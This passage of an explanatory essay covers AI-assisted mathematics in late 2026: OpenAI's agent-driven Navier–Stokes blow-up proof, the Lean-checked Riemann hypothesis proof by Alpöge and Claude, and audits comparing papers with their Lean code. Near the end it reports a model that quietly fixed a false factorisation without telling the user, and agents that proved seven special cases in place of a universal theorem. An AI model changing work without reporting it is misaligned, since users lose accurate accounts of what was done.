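The last row follows from the others and shows that ∫|u|³ eventually exceeds any limit. Neither the energy bound nor the L³ criterion rules out this flow.

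The vortex stretches very slowly, although OpenAI compares it to spaghetti. The ratio of height to radius grows like $\tau^{-h}$, so even with h close to 0.01, τ has to fall by a factor of about $10^{30}$ before the ratio doubles.

The radius shrinks like $\sqrt{\tau}$, which is also the distance over which viscosity acts in the remaining time $\tau$. Viscosity therefore neither dominates nor becomes negligible, and the profile has to balance it against the inflow at every moment. This means the proof can't start from a blow-up of the Euler equations and treat viscosity as a small correction. OpenAI proves all the estimates directly for the viscous equations.

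### Cancelling the infinite force

Inside the core, the main terms of the equation balance. Far from the axis, the fluid circles at a speed that obeys an equation like the heat equation, so that part needs no force either. But joining the two flows in the ring between them leaves a mismatch, and the force needed to make up for it becomes infinite as t approaches 1.

OpenAI's solution is to add short-lived pulses in the ring, small waves that carry momentum from one place to another. Suppose a pulse changes the fluid's outward velocity by a cos φ and its velocity around the axis by b cos φ, where φ runs through whole cycles around the ring. Each change averages to zero, but their product, ab cos² φ, averages to ab/2. If a and b are positive, fluid moving outward carries more spin than usual and fluid moving inward carries less, so both motions transport spin outward. The pulses can therefore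 supply the missing momentum without an outside force.

A very weak outside force starts each pulse, and the vortex amplifies it. The angular velocity in the ring falls steeply with distance from the axis, so a bit of fluid that spins slightly too fast drifts outward, where its surplus over the surrounding fluid is even larger and pushes it further out. The difference in angular velocity also shears the pulse, which shortens its wavelength. Eventually viscosity damps the pulse faster than the vortex can amplify it, and it dies away.

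The pulses have to supply two kinds of momentum, around the axis and along it. Each family of pulses transports them in its own ratio, so OpenAI uses two families. Making a pulse stronger increases what it transports but can't reverse the direction. For illustration, suppose one family supplies the two kinds in the proportions (2, 1) and the other in (1, 2). One unit of each supplies (3, 3). Supplying (3, 0) would take two units of the first family and minus one unit of the second, which is impossible. Much of the proof goes into designing a vortex whose mismatch the two families can supply.

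A perfectly symmetrical vortex doesn't work because the axial flow would vanish at its middle plane, and the pulses there would not grow enough. OpenAI therefore gives the vortex a slight upward bias, so that the axial flow helps amplify the pulses in the layer where rotation amplifies them only weakly.

The pulses cancel the worst part of the infinite force but leave smaller errors, some of which still become infinite or have infinite derivatives. Further corrections remove these order by order. When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the pressure gradient and the acceleration that keeps the fluid turning both grow about a millionfold, but the sum of all the terms and each of its derivatives must still approach a finite limit.

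### How OpenAI ran the search

OpenAI began training the internal model behind the proof on August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. That day, they set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups within which they could message each other.

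Some groups received statements (A) and (B) of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received (C) and (D), so OpenAI didn't have to guess the answer in advance. OpenAI describes the two pairs as the proof and the disproof, which is slightly inexact because (A) and (C) can both be true.

The unforced Euler problem was on a list of "easier" questions. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler proof in their prompt. The group that proved (C) and (D) had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. If the Euler agents were among the first, the group had at most about 38 hours to use their result.

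The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, about 20 times as many as Anthropic's agents needed to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The total across all the problems was about 300 billion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". A different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean proof.

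The Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers (C) and (D) for every positive viscosity, as well as the unforced Euler theorem. It has instructions for checking the proofs with `comparator`, and it uses a version of Lean newer than the one that fixed the Collatz bug.

OpenAI's researchers steered the run a good deal. They chose the problems, decided which groups should see which statements, and shifted computing power to Navier–Stokes when they recognised that the Euler result made it the best target. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model. They also encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas and passed these between groups. The successful group received this kind of guidance.

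By OpenAI's account, the mathematics in those follow-up prompts came from the agents themselves, so the researchers acted more like the directors of a large institute than co-authors. The Euler proof was a very large hint, and we don't know whether the agents would have succeeded with only the statement of the problem. But the Euler theorem is not a lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof, so an error in the Euler proof would not have undermined the Navier–Stokes theorem.

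The two groups disagree about how independent OpenAI's work was. Buckmaster argued that hardly anyone else was approaching the problem through a smooth force, and that a model would not find this route within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. He added that he did not know whether it had used their data and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ significantly, and it recognises the pair's priority on the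 forced Euler equations. Both groups owe a debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story in an interview with Quanta Magazine. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not cite them at first, and that OpenAI replaced it later the same day with a version one page longer. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

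### Removing the force

Many mathematicians regarded the smooth force as a loophole in the official problem. They wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, which OpenAI's theorem did not settle. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released two proofs about unforced fluids.

The first, written with Matei Coiculescu, concerns the Euler equations. OpenAI had already proved in September that these can blow up without a force, so the main gain is a proof that people can read. Lean has checked it too. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks it as the best digested of that day's three big announcements. (The third was Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.)

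The second is a 79-page paper on the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, in open space and in a periodic box. If the proof is complete, statements (A) and (B) are false.

Tao describes the strategy as one that experts had expected to work. It starts by using a computer to calculate a flow that is approximately discretely self-similar, meaning that after a certain time it turns into a smaller, faster copy of itself, and then keeps repeating this. Rigorous analysis then shows that a true solution lies close to the approximate one. This strategy is closer to Chen and Hou's method than to the cascade.

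The L³ criterion rules out a sequence of exact copies whose L³ norm stays bounded, but such a flow can still meet the criterion by leaving slower fluid behind as its centre shrinks. If the speed falls off like 1/r at distance r from the centre, then |u|³ falls off like 1/r³, and the region between r and 10r contributes the same amount to ∫|u|³ whatever r is. Each time the centre becomes ten times smaller, the total gains another such contribution, so it can grow without bound, as the criterion requires.

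The weak point in November was the computer calculation. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the pair published about 600,000 lines of Lean in some 2,270 files, but that this code assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. By November 21, they had not released this profile, which they call the certificate, though they promised it "soon" in their paper. They also had not published a separate check of the calculation with interval arithmetic. According to a note in the repository, they had not rebuilt the package after a last-minute patch.

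As a simpler example of such a certificate, suppose you want to prove that the equation x² = 2 has a solution, and you have this lemma: if some number a ≥ 1.4 satisfies |a² − 2| ≤ 0.001, then the equation has a solution within 0.0004 of a. Lean could check the lemma without anyone naming a suitable a. The certificate is the number 1.414, which completes the proof because it is at least 1.4 and its square, 1.999396, is within 0.001 of 2.

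Without a published certificate, the unforced Navier–Stokes result was in the same position on November 21 as the conditional theorems described earlier. Lean could confirm that a suitable profile would lead to a blow-up, but outsiders could not confirm that such a profile existed. Alpöge and Buckmaster did publish a cryptographic hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. When they release the file, readers can use the hash to check whether it is the one the pair had in November, but not whether the profile satisfies the required inequalities.

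This gap is much narrower than in a typical conditional theorem, because the missing part is a finite calculation that the pair say they have already done. Tao called the general strategy "broadly clear" but thought the paper needed more work to become a professionally written proof. He had already written in September that experts widely expected a blow-up without a force to be possible. Statement (A) is therefore probably false, but the released files did not yet prove this because the certificate was unpublished.

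## The Riemann hypothesis and other open problems settled in late 2026

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, the same day he and his co-authors released their two papers on unforced fluids. Proving statement (C) of the Navier–Stokes problem required only one force and one starting flow for each viscosity. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so no single example could prove it, although one counterexample could have refuted it.

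### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which is finite when s is a complex number with real part above 1. Exactly one well-behaved function extends it to all the other complex numbers except 1. That function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has real part ½.

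Mathlib already contained this statement before anyone had a proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The definition amounts to this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The arrows mean "implies", and `s.re` is the real part of s. The condition in brackets excludes the trivial zeros, and it uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function is undefined but Lean has to assign a value.

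The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β makes the number of primes up to x differ from its expected value by roughly $x^\beta$ for arbitrarily large x. Zeros off the line would come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so the smallest possible error is about √x. For x = $10^{40}$, that is about $10^{20}$.

Two partial results came first. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a smaller result about the zeros, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the request. In October, OpenAI released its proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This is a "weaker bound" of the kind described earlier, and it still allows an error of $10^{35}$ in the example. It was nevertheless a great advance, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences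 of the full hypothesis already follow from a bound of this kind. Number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks, and Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge's release was much harder to read. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), it consisted of a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it was over 250,000 pages long and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

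People guided this project more closely than they guided most of OpenAI's October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with results that mostly came from a single prompt. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from October 6 to November 16. He says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that he had seen succeed in a simpler setting. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his description of what followed: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

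An expert chose the direction, but he could not vouch for every step himself and had to rely on Lean for that, as everyone else did.

### From a bound on primes to the zeros

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps showing that the estimate implies the hypothesis.

Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. One way to measure how far the primes stray from their expected distribution is

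$$G(y) = \sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right) - y\ln y + (1+\gamma)\,y,$$

where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The sum comes to about 9.114, which makes G(10) about 1.861. The Riemann hypothesis forces G(y) to stay within about 0.046√y of ln 2π, which is 1.838. At y = 10 that allows a difference of 0.146, and the actual difference is only 0.023.

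A zero with real part β above ½ would add to G a wave whose height grows like $y^\beta$. The wave's crests would push G far above √y, so the proof needs only an upper bound of about that size. The proof bounds positive combinations of sums like G, chosen so that the wave from such a zero cannot cancel out. The bound needs to hold only on ranges from Y to $Y^{3/2}$ (from 10,000 to 1,000,000, say), as long as there are such ranges arbitrarily far out. This rules out zeros to the right of the line. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

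Lean has checked this part separately as a conditional theorem, like `main` in the earlier example, with the upper bound as an explicit hypothesis. The rest of the archive proves the upper bound.

The upper bound is the hard part. Its proof starts with an argument similar to one Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the 19th century. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, which is less than $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides 184,756, so their product, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189, divides it too and must also be less than $4^{10}$. A positive whole number is at least as large as any of its divisors, so a fairly small number with many prime divisors gives an upper bound on their product.

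Chebyshev's argument is far too crude to give an error of √x. Alpöge's proof also draws on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for curves over finite fields, where an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis was already a theorem. Stepanov bounded the number of points by finding a nonzero polynomial that vanishes many times at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most D/m.

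Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift adds some guaranteed divisibility by primes, but the loss from controlling denominators grows faster than the length of the chain. Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts for a sum over primes up to x.

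A toy version shows why that length might work. Suppose a chain of m lifts multiplies the error R by m, and the multiplied error is at most x + m². Then R is at most x/m + m. With x = 1,000,000, a chain of 100 lifts gives a bound of 10,100, a chain of 1,000 gives 2,000, and a chain of 10,000 gives 10,100 again. The bound is smallest when m = √x, where it equals 2√x, the size the hypothesis requires.

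The real calculation is much more complicated. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects arithmetic with symmetric functions.

### What the generalised version adds

The archive proves five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function but have coefficients that repeat in a pattern, as in

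$$1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots.$$

The signs here depend on whether a number leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and the zeros control how evenly the primes fall into those two groups. The zeros of other Dirichlet L-functions do the same for other divisors. For the divisor 10, they control how many primes end in each of 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Maier points out that mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families, which the proof does not cover. Work on these has begun. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites an Axiom preprint dated November 29 on the zeta functions of totally real fields, a type of number system.

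Nobody had vetted the generalised statements in advance, because Alpöge's release supplied its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes their conditions one at a time to find out what each does. Two of the statements concern only zeros with a real part strictly greater than 0, and that strictness turns out to be essential. Leaving the even numbers out of the zeta function's sum, for instance, gives the Dirichlet L-function

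$$\left(1 - 2^{-s}\right)\zeta(s).$$

The factor in brackets is zero at s = 2πik/ln 2 for every whole number k. These points all have real part 0, so the statement would have been false if the condition had been "at least 0". The greater danger, as with the altered Goldbach conjecture, was a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove, such as a condition that excluded too many zeros.

### The checks of November 21

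The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by answering Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | It is the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and everyone got the same exported proof |
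| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib | An exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Several people ran the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and other independent checkers | All accepted it |

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on.

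Using several kernels was especially important here because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also bypassed those checks. On November 22, a few long runs were still unfinished, including the kernel stages of the official `comparator` run that Buzzard was waiting for. People had also combined the proof with earlier Lean work to obtain Robin's inequality, which is related to Lagarias's inequality, and that result had already passed a full `comparator` run.

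On the day of the release, a self-described physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw, and repeated the claim after the certification. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) traces how social media accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread the claim, and reports that experts think everything has held up. To overturn the result, a critic would need to find an error in Mathlib's short definition or one that all the kernels share, not just strange-looking code in the middle of the proof.

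A definition inside a proof that is true of everything is dangerous only if the final statement uses it. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose a lemma proves that n is "good", but everything is "good" by definition. The lemma then gives no information about n, but the kernel accepted the later steps with nothing more than that to rely on. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Mathlib's definitions, so an empty definition elsewhere in the proof does not affect it.

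### A shorter proof, and the first explanations

Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof massively, and they soon did. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that the Lean community cut about a fifth of the lines in the first week. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original's length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines by Rubinstein's count and 478,000 by Dehaye's.

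The compact edition proves the same five statements. Rubinstein's group ran `comparator` on it with all six kernels available in Lean, and every kernel had accepted it after five hours. The runs still unfinished on November 22 therefore matter much less.

Dehaye found that more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition removed only 1.5% of the declarations that the final theorem depends on. He thinks a much shorter proof will take a new idea.

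Explanations for human readers have so far covered the easier parts. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that needs an upper bound only on average and only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). Holtz says she does not derive the arithmetic bound behind it.

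Here the Lean proof is complete, but the readable accounts prove only conditional theorems. Usually the gap is the other way round, as with Budden's claim, where the announcement promised a theorem and the Lean code fell far short of it. A paper whose title refers to a complete written proof appeared at the end of November, too recently for thorough refereeing. A written proof would certainly have an audience. Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge "nearly burst the lecture theatre", according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

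### Masullo's 940 pages

Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis on November 20, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil released it a year earlier than planned.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. A group that later went through the draft found gaps and false lemmas. Conrad said the draft would need major revisions before anyone could judge whether the approach works.

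Masullo's draft came out in a hurry, so it would be unfair to compare the two proofs as finished products, but people had to check them in very different ways. A kernel can check 17 million lines in a day and give a definite answer, whereas an expert had spent months on 940 pages without determining whether the proof was correct. AI readers made the search for errors much faster, but people still had to confirm each suspected error, and finding none wouldn't have proved the theorem.

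### Three other results

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was also a universal statement, but a false one. It held that every smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated December 4 by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere only continuously. Lean has checked the main result.

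One exotic sphere is enough for a disproof, but building it is only half the work. In symbols, the negation is

- ∃ M, M matches the sphere continuously, and ∀ f, f does not match M with the sphere smoothly

where M is a space and f is a map from M to the sphere. The second half is a universal statement about every possible map.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, is about polynomials whose values lie between 0 and 1 when each of their n variables is 1 or −1. It says that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one variable has a substantial influence on it. The guaranteed amount of influence depends on the polynomial's degree and on how much its values vary, but not on n. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need.

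Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that the startup Physical Superintelligence had announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

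The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs in the long run. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). No single number system can refute the conjecture, because it concerns long-run frequencies. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case on December 2. A team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

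| Result | Logical form | Human guidance | Formal check | Do people understand the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Universal | Months of work with an expert | All five theorems, in Lean | Only in outline |
| Smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture (false) | Existential, with a universal part | Not reported | Main result, in Lean | Too recent to tell |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Universal | Little reported | Lean certificate | Yes |
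| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Universal, about long-run frequencies | A mathematician guided the agents | Main theorems, by computer | Not reported |

### Do universal proofs need more help?

The results in the table do not show that AI systems need more help to prove that something always holds than to find an exception. The two with the clearest record of expert guidance, the Riemann hypothesis and the case of Cohen–Lenstra, are both universal. But the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is also universal, and three days of running seem to have been enough. Most of the general proofs in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is existential, took about 10,000 agents and a good deal of steering by researchers.

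Length is an even worse guide. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was enormous, but within five days a proof of exactly the same statements appeared that was 230 times shorter. Most of the original length must therefore have come from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof, not from the theorem's logical form.

The four results can't establish a pattern, because they come from four companies whose accounts of who did what are uneven, and especially because all four are successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* did count failures, but GPT-6 Astra solved only five conjectures there, far too few to separate the two kinds.

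## Comparing written papers with their Lean code

Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a full written argument. By contrast, OpenAI published hundreds of papers in ordinary mathematical language in October 2026 and added Lean code to some of them. Readers of a paper with Lean code can check whether the Lean theorem means the same as the paper's theorem (statement fidelity) and whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument (proof fidelity). If the theorems differ, the paper's theorem may be false even though Lean accepted the code. If only the proofs differ, the theorem is true, but the paper's argument may still be wrong.

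### OpenAI's October papers

About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena. Kevin Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI announced formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more, but never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company went ahead with the release while some formalisations were incomplete.

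His example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns local rings, which describe a geometric shape near a point. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how badly the shape fails to be smooth there. It is 1 at a smooth point of a curve and 2 at the sharp tip of the curve y² = x³. A map from one local ring R to another, S, is called flat if, roughly, S is spread evenly over R. The conjecture is that whenever such a flat map exists, the multiplicity of S is at least that of R.

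The word "flat" is essential. Setting x = t² and y = t³ maps the ring at the sharp tip into the ring of power series in t. The multiplicity drops from 2 to 1, which can happen only because this map isn't flat.

OpenAI's paper claims to prove the conjecture in every dimension and characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this result alone an impressive achievement, but anyone who wants to accept the full conjecture as proved still has to trust the rest of the written argument.

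Running `comparator` would not reveal the difference, because the tool checks whichever theorem is in its challenge file. OpenAI, the company claiming the proof, wrote the Lean statement and put it in a folder of challenge files for the tool, so a successful run would confirm that the code proves Corollary 5.4.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining 250 or so theorems would fail his tests, but nobody had systematically compared them with their papers when he wrote in November. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code. That is only slight evidence in favour of Lean, since more than half of all the papers had none.

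### When the statement needs thousands of lines

Buzzard could tell what the Lech code proves by reading its statement. It is much harder for a reader to do this with the proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which has 10,000 lines of supporting code.

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. The cycle class map is a rule that assigns an algebraic object, called a cohomology class, to each smaller shape of this kind inside a larger one. The conjecture is that combinations of these smaller shapes produce every class of a certain type. Mathlib doesn't have the cycle class map, which is one reason the Lean statement needs so much extra code. A mistake in a definition in that code could turn the conjecture into a different one.

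Careful experts make such mistakes even with much shorter statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements, without proofs, for the main theorems of 50 papers in a leading journal. They reviewed every statement by hand, but AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false.

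Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. One paper, for example, bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0. A literal translation would have been false, so the team wrote the evidently intended statement, and asked the authors when the intent was unclear.

The formalised papers were mostly the easier ones. The team rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and formalised none of the 74 in the two hardest categories. By early October, Formal Conjectures, the public collection of open problems, had 3,604 statements and had needed 511 corrections.

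A successful proof is also some evidence that the formal statement is right, as Buzzard argued about Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Its strength as evidence depends on how hard the theorem is to prove. Suppose people write 100 formal statements of true theorems and get 20 wrong, about the same share as in the audit by Browning and colleagues, and that ten of the wrong statements are false and the other ten are too easy.

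In a hypothetical set of 100 theorems translated from papers into Lean, 20 translations are wrong, ten because they are false and ten because they are accidentally easier to prove than the original theorem. An AI system that can prove anything true will prove the 80 correct translations and the ten easy ones, so 11% of the statements it proves are wrong, compared with 20% of all the translations. But if the theorems are hard and the system proves only 20 of the correct translations, plus the ten easy ones, a third of the statements it proves are wrong. A successful proof would then make a mistranslation more likely, because the system proves a larger share of the easy statements than of the correct ones.

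Buzzard's argument therefore works best for theorems that mathematicians have already proved, like the classification, and worst for difficult open problems. The published proof of the classification is over ten thousand pages long, so a surprisingly short Lean proof would be a warning sign. Browning and colleagues applied the same idea in their audit by telling the models that an easy proof of one of the statements would be a wonderful outcome, because it would probably expose an error.

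One could also test Axiom's definitions directly by proving that each exceptional group on the list is simple and has the right number of members. The smallest should have 7,920. A definition that accidentally allowed other groups would fail this test. The Hodge statement had no proof when Buzzard wrote, but people could still test its definitions on cases of the conjecture that mathematicians have already settled.

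### Counting what has been formalised

Lean statements match the written ones least well in large projects that report their progress as a number of verified declarations. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, read the code, couldn't find a statement without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. They add that another reader, Brian Nugent, found that the algebraic geometry results Meta's system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib.

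Meta had checked for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems, and its failure shows that an AI review can be worthless. But the AI review by Browning and colleagues found real mistakes that people had missed. One difference is that people checked the models' findings in that review before acting on them.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, audited their own agents' translation of a textbook on differential equations. Some Lean theorems had extra hypotheses, and others covered only part of a definition or theorem. One theorem in the book applies to n × n matrices of a certain kind for every n. The agents proved seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. Lean accepted all seven, but together they don't prove the universal statement.

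The audit relied on an AI judge, so two team members regraded a sample of 20 items. They agreed with 18 of the judge's verdicts. In the other two cases, the judge had misinterpreted a Mathlib convention and so rejected a faithful translation.

Progress counts can also mislead even when every individual statement is accurate. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, examined a campaign on the platform Prove2Me to find faster ways of multiplying large whole numbers. The aim is to multiply two n-digit numbers in time proportional to $n(\log n)^{1-\kappa}$, with κ as large as possible. About 88% of the campaign's theorems were labelled "Proved", but only five of its ten main goals were. By their reading, three of those five establish the full claim, and the other two cover only fixed tables of numbers.

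Gustas Mickus also asked a DeepSeek model to work on one of the open goals. Lean accepted 21 new theorems from it, but none of them helped with the missing step, and two described the wrong arrangement of the data. The model also wrote $12^{1/7}$ in a way that made Lean compute 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, which gives 0. The expression therefore equalled 1 instead of about 1.43, and Lean gave no error.

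One person made all the judgements in this audit, and the pair say that a second should repeat them.

### A false proof that became a true one

Bastounis and colleagues are more concerned with proof fidelity, and they begin with a deliberately bad proof. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x \ge -1.$$

The written proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because p(0) = 1 but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² = −1. The correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), does prove the theorem, because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0.

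They gave the false proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for a Lean version that compiles. The model worked out the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. In Lean, such a proof could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
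```

The line that begins with `have` states the factorisation, and `ring` proves it. If that line contained the false factorisation, `ring` would fail, so Lean would catch the error in a faithful translation. But Lean's output can't show the user that the model corrected the error before submitting the proof and didn't report it.

A model can also replace a correct argument with another correct one. In the second example, the theorem is that the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0 when A is a symmetric matrix. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, then adds up the squares of the resulting diagonal entries. The Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds up the squares of all the original entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), both methods give 18.

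These substitutions follow from how the models work. Let X be the Lean statement of the theorem, which somebody has already checked. The usual procedure is:

```
while Lean has not accepted a proof of X:
    the model writes or revises a Lean proof, using the paper as a guide
    Lean checks whether it proves X
```

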